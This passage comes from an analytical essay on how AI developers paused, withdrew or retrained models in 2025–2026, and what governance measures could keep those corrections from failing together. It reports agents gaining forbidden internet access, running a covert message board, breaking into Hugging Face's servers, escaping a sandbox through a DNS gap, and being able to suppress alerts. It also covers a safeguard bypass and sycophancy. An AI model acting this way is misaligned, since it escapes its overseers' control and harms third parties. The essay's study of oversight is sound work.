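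Companies also made more recalls for minor defects as women joined their boards. Companies can more easily avoid announcing these recalls, so the researchers interpret the increase as closer adherence to the rules.

The results may reflect other improvements that companies made while appointing women, such as hiring better safety staff, though the researchers ran several statistical checks for this. The study also covers an industry with a strong regulator and well-defined recall categories. For AI developers, it is most relevant to withdrawal and offers no evidence about pauses, because these companies were correcting products that patients already used.

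Executive pay may matter too. In *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (2015), Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak examined chief executives' stock options at companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration. An option gives its holder the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, so she gains if the share price rises and can leave the option unused if it falls.

Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and an executive holds options to buy them at that price. A careful launch would leave the price unchanged, while a hasty one would have an even chance of raising it to $150 or cutting it to $20. The hasty launch would earn her an average of $25 per option, because she gains $50 if the price rises and loses nothing if it falls. For shareholders, the average value of a share would drop to $85. Her options therefore give her a financial reason to launch hastily, even though doing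 so is bad for shareholders and worse for anyone the product injures.

In one study, companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in options were more likely to have product recalls, and had more of them. The link was weaker for founders and for executives who had been in the job longer. It may not be causal, because companies that want rapid growth may both pay in options and take more risks with products.

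The two studies also interpret recalls differently. The study of pay treats more recalls as a sign of unsafe products, while the study of boards treats more recalls of minor defects as a sign of honesty. The number of models an AI developer has withdrawn is similarly hard to interpret. A company with no withdrawals might have excellent models or a leader unwilling to withdraw flawed ones.

The finding about stock options may apply less to the people who run the leading developers, because several are founders. Altman received no shares in OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. But reputation and the wish to be first can still influence a leader with no financial stake, and a study of pay can't measure that influence.

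### What a strong leader can do

The same concentration of authority allows a company to make a costly correction quickly. After someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules in 1982 and killed seven people around Chicago, Johnson & Johnson, under its chairman James Burke, recalled about 31 million bottles within days, which cost roughly $100 million. A divided board might have waited to see whether the deaths were confined to one city. The recall decision was easier in one respect than withdrawing a faulty AI model, because the company hadn't caused the poisoning and wasn't admitting a mistake.

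AI developers' leaders have also accepted setbacks. Altman and Brockman cited the competitive disadvantage of OpenAI's September pause when they called for common safety standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Anthropic delayed pretraining new models for six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If that is accurate, no public failure forced its leaders to act.

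A founder with secure control can also accept a fall in the share price more easily than a hired executive can. Shareholders can't dismiss Zuckerberg over a bad quarter, so he could withdraw Meta's most popular model if he thought it dangerous. A committee might take days to agree, and each member might prefer someone else to take the blame for the lost revenue.

But the same security protects a leader who is wrong. Speed also matters much less when a company resumes work than when it stops. A chief executive may need to halt a dangerous training run within the hour, but if the board took another week to approve restarting it, the company would usually lose only that week.

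## What developers actually did in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped parts of their training more than once in 2026, and other developers held back or restricted models. There are too few cases for statistical analysis, but they give some idea of whether a company that fails at one kind of correction also fails at the others. OpenAI has published the most about its decisions, including an account of a warning it missed.

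### The attack on Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began reinforcement learning runs for several research models that it did not plan to release. Copies of the models worked as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. In many of the runs, the agents had no permitted way to reach the internet or one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how they did both through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. On 12 May, an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent got Artifactory to send a request to the internet on its behalf.

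In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed that agents were using a message board and had forbidden internet access. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic knocked Artifactory out of service. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or what it meant. Security staff fixed a known vulnerability, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. By 8 July the agents had internet access and a message board again.

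In the evaluation, ExploitGym, agents have to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck began looking for answers on other companies' computers. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face login credentials that people had accidentally exposed online, and by the next day agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and the company began stopping the evaluation runs that day. It linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and admitted its involvement on 21 July.

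OpenAI acted within a day of its alarm, but almost eight weeks after its staff first saw the behaviour. In those weeks it did not halt the runs or change the training, which was reinforcing a tendency to probe for hidden files and weak points. Both failures occurred because the same warning did not reach people who could act on it. Customers had never had access to these models, so withdrawal was not yet an issue.

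That failure seems to reflect a weak safety culture more than a decision to put competition or revenue first. Nobody with authority appears to have weighed the danger and chosen to continue. Money may have mattered earlier, when OpenAI decided what to monitor. Its monitoring did not cover these evaluations, and OpenAI later found that its newer monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

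After the alarm, OpenAI isolated the main model's weights and imposed the pauses described earlier. It was harder to decide what to do about GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use. Sol agents had reproduced one of the exploits and copied some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI kept Sol available to customers, arguing that its normal safeguards would have prevented the attack. It found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in such tests. If that is right, withdrawing Sol would have done little good, but the evidence comes from OpenAI, which would have lost sales by withdrawing it.

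### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity capability in Astra, its next major model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company promised to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, and voluntarily told the White House. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI acted on its own test results, although the attack had already made it rebuild many of its research systems.

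The slowdown was partial. In mid-August, OpenAI was still running the Astra training and evaluations that met its new security standard, while a significant number of other jobs were on hold. It moved safety work to the secure systems first. The largest run, intended for future versions of Astra, restarted on 28 August.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning, but initially limited its advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

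OpenAI had a lot at stake in the launch. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra's training run was the company's largest ever and used more than 100,000 chips. The published safety results were encouraging. When users tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber work in tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the July attack, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

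These results justify some of OpenAI's confidence, but the company designed and ran the tests itself. The model refused 91.5% of the tricks, which left OpenAI's other filters to stop about one in twelve.

### The September pause and the end of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, during a search exercise, a research model escaped restrictions that were supposed to limit it to a stored copy of the web. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, which quotes OpenAI's incident report, the model found a gap in the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. After a test question returned the answer that Paris is the capital of France, the model sent 18 more. Fourteen contained clues from its task, and four asked for ways to search or reach the web.

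Monitoring worked much better than it had in May, but the shutdown did not. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and staff were unsure whether the run should have ended. Someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

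News reports disagree about what caused the pause that followed. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) links it to incidents on federal websites during the summer, because OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing those incidents. A syndicated report published by NDTV dates the escape to 2 September, but OpenAI's incident report and a later company statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), both give 20 September. The company also says it restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which fits only the later date, so the "2" in the syndicated report is probably a typo for "20".

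The full pause may have been shorter than 11 days. OpenAI stopped the affected run on 20 September and "subsequently decided" to stop other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. If it made that decision on the day of the announcement, the full pause lasted six days.

OpenAI also abandoned the model that had escaped, although the reward signal in its training already penalised the behaviour correctly. It planned a new training run with more alignment work, which would cost more than giving the existing model another round of training. No customer depended on the abandoned model.

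During the pause, teams of OpenAI's agents tried to break out of its research systems. Some services still had outside connections for uses such as logging and authentication, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI then resumed training its most capable models without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not explain what improvements would justify restoring access.

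OpenAI later introduced a central shutdown system called Control Room. A research model's software must get permission from Control Room before producing an answer, so staff or an automated monitor can stop the work by refusing permission. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that stopping the work takes at most 35 seconds. The most advanced research models also stop if Control Room fails.

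In late September OpenAI also dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had done worse than its predecessor in safety tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). This may have been OpenAI's most expensive correction, since the company was about to hold its annual developer conference and would soon fall short of its revenue target. But releasing the model could have led to lawsuits and lost business customers, so OpenAI also had commercial reasons not to release it.

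### Anthropic's two periods of restraint

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during badly configured tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic nevertheless said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An outsider comparing the two companies in mid-August would have wrongly concluded that only one of them had paused.

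On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. This was Anthropic's second period of restraint, and by the company's account no accident had prompted it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, which Amodei acknowledged would make up some of the lost time.

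UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that Anthropic had suspended the public release of new frontier models and had found and fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait.

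The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic listed its shares, so a fall in the share price could no longer reduce the amount raised. Anthropic may have waited for that reason, or the safety work may have reached this stage only in November. Either way, the company accepted a delay soon after gaining public shareholders, who could sell in response.

### The government's order to suspend Claude Fable 5

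In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, alongside Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security partners. Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

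On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it cut off all users. This shows that a developer can withdraw its newest model within a day, even when customers are paying for it. A company that leaves such a model running is therefore more likely to be unwilling to withdraw it than unable.

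Anthropic disputed the danger, reporting that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It also trained a better safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence.

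Without the order, Anthropic would probably have kept the model in use while improving the classifier, since it considered the bypass minor. That would have been reasonable if its tests were right, so the case is poor evidence that commercial pressure had prevented a necessary withdrawal.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Less is known about decisions at the other large developers. Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to *United Daily News*, and limited early access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced that model on 30 September. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company shelved a model because it was dangerous or because it wasn't good enough to sell. It is similarly hard to tell whether a company limited access for safety or because it was short of computing power.

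Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had held back a Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He mentioned this while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so the delay supported his argument that companies can be trusted to stop on their own.

xAI made a slower and more limited correction. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. On 9 January 2026 the company restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. It blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes on 14 January, after governments had opened investigations or cut off access. Reuters reporters still obtained sexualised images from Grok in February.

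Restricting image features to subscribers let xAI reduce the abuse without giving up subscription income, and may have led some users to subscribe. It did not help people whose photographs were altered by paying users.

### The decisions side by side

The table includes two earlier cases, the GPT-4o rollback and OpenAI's decision in July 2025 to delay its first open-weight model in years. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch* quotes Sam Altman as explaining that nobody can recall its weights after release. OpenAI released the delayed model in August 2025.

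| Developer and decision | Trigger | Main pressure | Time to act | Stopped | Continued | Known cost | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o rollback, April 2025 | Sycophantic answers | Users | 3 days | The updated version | ChatGPT, on the old version | Not published | Rollback took about a day; training changed |
| OpenAI: open-weight model, July 2025 | Unfinished safety tests | Internal | Before release | The release | Work on other models | A few weeks' delay | Released in August |
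| OpenAI: pause after Hugging Face, July 2026 | Security alert | Internal, then public | Same day from the alert; almost 8 weeks from first sighting | Research with tools; some RL for two weeks; largest run until 28 August | Products and smaller runs | $4–15 million in computing to investigate (estimate), plus delays | Restarted in stages |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Cybersecurity tests | Internal | Within days | Parts of development; advanced cyber features for most users | Training that met the new standard | Delay of unknown length | Released 3 September with limits |
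| OpenAI: September pause, 2026 | Model reached an outside chatbot | Internal | 2.5 hours for the run; up to 5 days for the rest | Training, evaluation and tool use of top models | Less capable models | 6 to 11 days | Restarted offline on 1 October |
| OpenAI: model that escaped in September | Same escape | Internal | Up to 5 days | Its training, permanently | Other models | Work already done on it | Fresh run planned |
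| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Safety tests | Internal | Before release | The release | GPT-6 Astra | Unknown loss of sales | OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 |
| Anthropic: summer pauses, 2026 | Security failures during tests | Internal and public | Unclear | External cyber evaluations; riskier RL environments | Other work | Several weeks for the RL environments | RL pause ended after several weeks |
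| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Safeguard bypass | US government | Same day as the order | All access to two models | Older models | 19 days without Fable 5 | Returned with a new classifier |
| Anthropic: pretraining delay, November 2026 | No incident, says Anthropic | Internal | Before training | Next pretraining run; new public releases | Products and smaller research | At least six weeks | Review due in January |
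| Google: Gemini 3.5 Pro, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Before release | The release | Other Gemini models | Unknown | Shelved |
| Meta: Muse delay, 2026 | Safety and security concerns | Internal, says Zuckerberg | Before release | The launch | Unclear | Unknown | Unclear |
| Meta: teenagers' chatbot characters, January 2026 | Unsafe conversations | Lawsuits and press | Almost 2 years from staff request | Teenagers' access | Adults' access | Not published | Suspended until Meta had parental controls |
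| xAI: Grok images, January 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | Users and governments | About 2 weeks | Some image editing | Most of Grok | Not published | Problem partly remained |

### Whether the decisions failed together

OpenAI's missed warning in May is the clearest joint failure in the table. The best example of corrections working together is the company's response in September, when it stopped the run, paused similar work and abandoned the model within five days.

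OpenAI had the same chief executive, most of the same rivals and at least as much need for revenue in September as in May. If race pressure and revenue dependence alone determined when OpenAI stopped a run, it should have been about as slow both times. It was much faster in September because its software now monitored these runs and its staff were expecting trouble. This suggests that better detection and reporting can overcome a good deal of commercial pressure, at least when the correction involves an internal model and lasts about a week.

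The developers also paused training more readily than they withdrew leading models. In these cases, none of them chose to withdraw its leading model entirely because of a danger. This pattern looks more like the effect of revenue dependence than of race pressure. In the threshold model, revenue dependence makes a company give up withdrawal but keep the pause, while race pressure makes it give up the pause first.

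But the comparison isn't quite fair. Several of the worst incidents involved models that customers had never used, so the developers had nothing to withdraw. OpenAI may also have been right that Sol was much safer with its usual safeguards. A better test would be a popular model with a serious danger that the developer could not quickly block, and no case in the table clearly fits.

### Costly pauses during fast growth

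This record could mean that the pressures developers share have little effect on their decisions. Altman wrote in August that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", before any common safety standards existed, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI did so while preparing to sell shares, and Anthropic delayed its next model soon after selling its own shares. If commercial pressure had little effect, pauses would be expected to last as long as the danger requires, regardless of planned launches or financing.

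The evidence that these pauses were costly is weaker than it appears. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, or roughly one to three hours of revenue at the company's reported third-quarter total of $10 billion. The delay to research was a much larger cost, which OpenAI described as great without publishing a figure. OpenAI also kept its products running, so the pauses provide little evidence of whether it would give up current revenue.

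OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence for this reading, because it affected a product the company was about to sell. Anthropic's delay is also hard to explain if competition leaves a company no choice. Both cases show that companies sometimes act against commercial pressure, but outsiders can't tell how much danger it takes for them to do so, because only the companies know how bad the test results were or what Anthropic feared.

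### Brief action after public harm

The opposite reading is that commercial and organizational pressures are strong, and that companies stop only after public harm and only for as long as they must. If this is right, we would expect corrections to follow accidents or bad publicity, leave the main products untouched and end before the repairs are complete.

Much of the table fits the first of these predictions. Users, reporters, lawsuits or governments helped bring about the corrections to GPT-4o, Meta's characters and Grok. OpenAI's August slowdown, its September pause and Anthropic's delay began with internal evidence or judgment, but all three came after the attack on Hugging Face, when lawmakers and many employees were already demanding more caution. That scandal may have made these later decisions easier. OpenAI's 2025 delay of its open-weight model is an exception. It followed no comparable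 accident, and Altman announced it on the same day that a Chinese competitor, Moonshot AI, released an open model.

Most of the pauses were also short. OpenAI stopped RL training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer, and stopped training its most capable models for at most 11 days in September. Its largest run waited about 40 days after the July alarm to restart, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. A short pause is a good result if the repairs are finished, but OpenAI ended its summer pause with serious holes still open. The September escape came 23 days after the largest run restarted, and OpenAI's agents then found weaknesses in almost every remaining connection.

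OpenAI might have missed those holes even with twice as much time, because it found many of them only after agents used large amounts of computing power to search for them. Still, the second pause changed OpenAI's methods more than the first did. Outside confirmation is limited. The Straits Times reports that an earlier review by METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither organization had verified this.

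Developers may also become more cautious by copying one another. Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet two weeks before OpenAI announced its own ban, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*. A developer loses less ground by accepting an inconvenience that an important rival has already accepted.

### Repairs in place of withdrawals

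A company might also make few withdrawals because it can repair its models quickly. On this view, pausing, withdrawing and retraining are partly alternatives to one another. A developer that can train a fault away or block it with a filter has less reason to remove the model, and one that has held back a dangerous model will not need to withdraw it later.

Suppose a company finds ten serious faults in models that people are using. It repairs eight within a day and withdraws the models with the other two. Someone counting only withdrawals would record two corrections and eight failures, although the company had dealt with every fault. If four of the repairs had only hidden the problem, the count would be the same, but users would still be exposed to those four faults. An observer has to check whether the repairs worked to tell the two cases apart.

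The hypothesis predicts that developers will withdraw a model only when they have no quick repair, and will restore it as soon as they have one. It also predicts that they will be more cautious before releasing a model that nobody can recall, which is the reason OpenAI gave for delaying its open-weight model. Access to Fable 5 returned soon after Anthropic had built a new classifier, which also fits the hypothesis, although the government decided when the withdrawal began and when it could end. OpenAI similarly relied on existing safeguards for Sol and limited Astra's most dangerous features instead of withholding the whole model from customers.

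GPT-4o fits this pattern less well, because OpenAI had a quick repair and still rolled back the update. Two of OpenAI's September decisions also show a limit to substitution. It discarded the escaped model instead of training it a little further, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra instead of adding a filter and releasing it on time. Neither model had customers yet, and developers seem more willing to choose the more drastic correction when nobody would lose a service they already use, which is also consistent with the effect of revenue dependence.

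Using one protection in place of another can be sensible and still leave the company less safe than a list of three protections suggests. If a developer always repairs a model instead of withdrawing it, people are relying on the repair and on the tests that judge it. OpenAI's rebuilding of Artifactory in July shows the risk, although it repaired the surrounding system and did not retrain a model. Security staff fixed what they knew about, evaluations resumed, and the agents soon found another way out. OpenAI had needed a pause because nobody involved knew how much was wrong, but it made the repair instead.

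### Incidents and decisions that stay hidden

Most of the entries rely on what developers chose to publish. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that OpenAI, while dealing with the Hugging Face attack, kept quiet about agents using a wiki page as another message board. OpenAI later disclosed the case and began working on rules for reporting such incidents. TechSpot adds that an agent got around restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics site in June 2026 and that OpenAI didn't tell the authorities until September.

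OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This openness makes its record look worse than the records of companies that may have had similar incidents but disclosed less. It is also why OpenAI accounts for half the rows in the table, so the patterns there may reflect OpenAI more than the industry.

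The table also leaves out any corrections that executives considered and refused, so it can't show how often developers acted. The 14 corrections listed would be 82% of those considered if developers refused three in these two years, but 25% if they refused 42.

Those missing cases matter most for deciding between the readings. If commercial pressure were weak, there would be few refusals, mostly over faults that turned out to be minor, whereas strong pressure would produce many refusals, concentrated just before product launches and share sales. If companies were mainly making other corrections instead of withdrawing models, the records would show a prompt repair for most refused withdrawals, and the fault would not return. Press releases and incident reports can't settle the question, but an auditor with access to a developer's internal alerts and decision records could check all of this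 in a few months.

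## Measures that separate the decisions

Records can show whether a developer's decisions to pause, withdraw and retrain fail together. Making these failures independent requires changing who decides, what is lost by making a correction, or what the decision-maker knows. It helps to compare measures by which cause of joint failure they weaken and whether they still work when the company is under pressure. A measure that works only in calm times adds little, because nearly all joint failures happen at companies that are already compromised.

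### What an outside decision-maker adds

In the earlier example, each decision fails 16% of the time and all three fail together 4.3% of the time. Suppose an outside body takes over one of them, say withdrawal. It is no wiser than the company and also fails 16% of the time, but its failures have nothing to do with the company's condition. The chance that all three fail is now

0.16 × (0.2 × 0.6² + 0.8 × 0.05²) = 0.16 × 0.074 = 1.2%

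The part in brackets is the chance that the company gets both of its remaining decisions wrong. The outside body errs as often as the company would have, but at different times. When the company is compromised, the body fails 16% of the time, whereas the company would have failed 60%. When the company is sound, the body fails more often than the company would have, but the other two decisions then usually succeed.

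The outside body would have to fail about 58% of the time before the chance of a triple failure returned to 4.3%. A regulator that failed that often would still be unacceptable, because it would get more than half of the necessary withdrawals wrong. The calculation leaves out unnecessary withdrawals, which hurt users too.

The benefit shrinks if the body isn't really independent, for example because its officials hope to work for the company one day or know only what the company tells them. If the body decides as the company would have in half of all cases, the chance of a triple failure rises from 1.2% to 2.8%. If it always does, the chance returns to 4.3%. The body's overall failure rate stays at 16% throughout, so counting its mistakes wouldn't reveal that the company had captured it.

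Giving one body more decisions can also make joint failure more likely. If the body takes over both withdrawal and retraining, and always gets both right or both wrong, all three decisions fail together 2.6% of the time, more than twice as often as when it handled only one. This happens because the body is now a common cause of failure in both decisions. Two bodies with separate staff and evidence would reduce the figure to 0.4%.

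### Triggers fixed in advance

A company can decide beforehand which result will stop a training run or take a model offline. OpenAI's Critical threshold and its 30-minute limit for dismissing alerts both work this way. Deciding beforehand reduces the influence of race pressure and revenue dependence, because nobody has to weigh the danger against that week's losses when the result appears. It also leaves less to a leader's judgment. It does little to fix a poor safety culture, since someone still has to notice and report the event.

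Pressure can still affect the decision when leaders interpret or rewrite the trigger. Anthropic removed its promise to pause as its models were approaching the level at which the promise would have applied. A company could guard against this by requiring a delay of, say, six months before any change that weakens a trigger takes effect. Leaders in a close race would then get no immediate benefit from making such a change. But the company would need an outsider to enforce the delay, because its leaders could otherwise abolish that too.

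Triggers also miss faults that nobody expected, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, and software can fail to act on them. According to the Associated Press, California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites the company's October report that agents working inside it could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The same month, METR urged developers to treat monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure.

### An officer or committee that can stop work

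Giving an officer or committee the power to stop work mainly reduces the fourth cause, reliance on the judgment of a few leaders. OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust already have some of this power. To use it under pressure, they would need their own staff and evidence, the ability to act within hours, and protection from dismissal by the people whose work they stop.

A safety committee's weakest point is probably its access to information. Not For Private Gain calls the July 2026 attack the most significant test yet of the OpenAI nonprofit's safety oversight. The leaders who handled the 4 July outage didn't know about the agents' message board, so a committee that relied on their briefings wouldn't have known either, however strong its legal powers.

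A company can also make stopping easier than restarting by letting any one of several people halt a run but requiring all of them to approve restarting it. If three people each independently miss a real danger 30% of the time, all three will miss it 2.7% of the time. This arrangement also produces more false alarms. If each person wrongly stops a safe run 5% of the time, the company will stop about 14% of its safe runs. It can tolerate that when a stop lasts an hour, but much less easily when each stop delays a launch by a month.

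### Changing what a correction costs

O'Brien and colleagues propose substitute models, a shared insurance pool, and contract terms that permit withdrawal, all of which would reduce dependence on revenue. The pool is still only a proposal. A developer could also set money aside to cover lost sales, though a company short of cash will be tempted to spend it. The reserve would be more dependable if an outside trustee released the money only after a withdrawal.

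Liability makes it more expensive to leave a dangerous model in use. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) suggests offering AI developers a liability cap similar to the one for American nuclear operators, in return for certified safety practices. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps those operators' liability for radiation damage at the most insurance the industry can get. Victims can expect quick compensation, but the cap does not limit the damage itself.

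A liability cap could easily make corrections rarer. In the threshold model, capping the company's liability at 500 instead of 1,000 would reduce the expected harm from 50 to 25, and the company would make none of the three corrections. Offering a cap in exchange for certification is worthwhile only if the certificate requires prompt corrections and the certifier checks for them.

Kierans and colleagues also explain why a developer can't rely on the excuse that its rivals would have done the same. In a 1932 case, an American court found a tugboat's owner careless for not carrying a working radio receiver, even though most tugs had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. That rule reduces the pressure to race a little, but courts apply it years after the harm, and a leader who expects to have left by then may ignore it.

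### Protection for people who report

Warnings are less likely to be lost in a company with a poor culture if employees can safely report them above their managers. The Decoder reports that in May 2024 OpenAI removed contract clauses that required employees to stay silent and let the company take back stock options.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids AI developers from punishing staff who manage the most serious risks when they report those risks to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel and pass the reports to their directors at least every quarter. In the European Union, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had legal protection since August 2026.

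Executives can't suspend this protection in a difficult month, because it comes from outside the company. But it has large gaps. The California law covers breaches of the law itself and catastrophic dangers, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. A tester who thinks a model flatters its users would not qualify, so the law is more likely to help with a pause than with routine retraining. It also doesn't clearly protect someone who takes a concern to an outside evaluator, which was the central issue in the dispute over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers. And quarterly reports to directors are slow. At OpenAI, less than eight weeks passed between staff first seeing the forbidden internet access and the company's alarm going off.

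### The pledges on embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every leading developer admit outside evaluators and give them much the same access as its own employees. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the plan immediately, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

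Outsiders have tested models for years, and OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4. An embedded evaluator can also examine the company, and may find a warning that its managers have lost. In the threshold model, a company that loses half of each warning makes no corrections. If evaluators raised the share that reaches the leader from 50% to 90%, the harm reported to the leader would rise from 25 to 45 and all three corrections would go ahead. Evaluators would help much less with a leader who hears the whole warning and discounts it, unless they could publish their findings and so give the leader more to lose by not acting.

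Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports on 5 October, although each had publicly endorsed evaluators' independence, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals, and one idea under discussion was to have company staff watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

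Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR ten days later. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table draws on CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and the blogger thezvi.

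| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six METR staff with offices and company computers | Six people for four months from Apollo; six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, data, code and records for each task; no access to the staff messaging system, Slack |
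| Contact with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague working on the same risks | Apollo speaks to approved staff and can ask for others |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its findings; Transluce can't publish results on models used only internally |
| Power to halt anything | None in the published terms | None in the published terms |

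Anthropic's arrangement comes much closer to the September pledge, but it excludes model architecture. That matters because a model's design helps determine whether anyone can read its reasoning. Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI's agreements fall well short of employee-like access. METR's first task covers only the company's largest reinforcement learning run, which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. As thezvi points out, none of the four assignments includes checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments,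 although Amodei had made this one of the evaluators' main tasks. The three dismissed researchers say the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. In an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI said that the industry has no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen.

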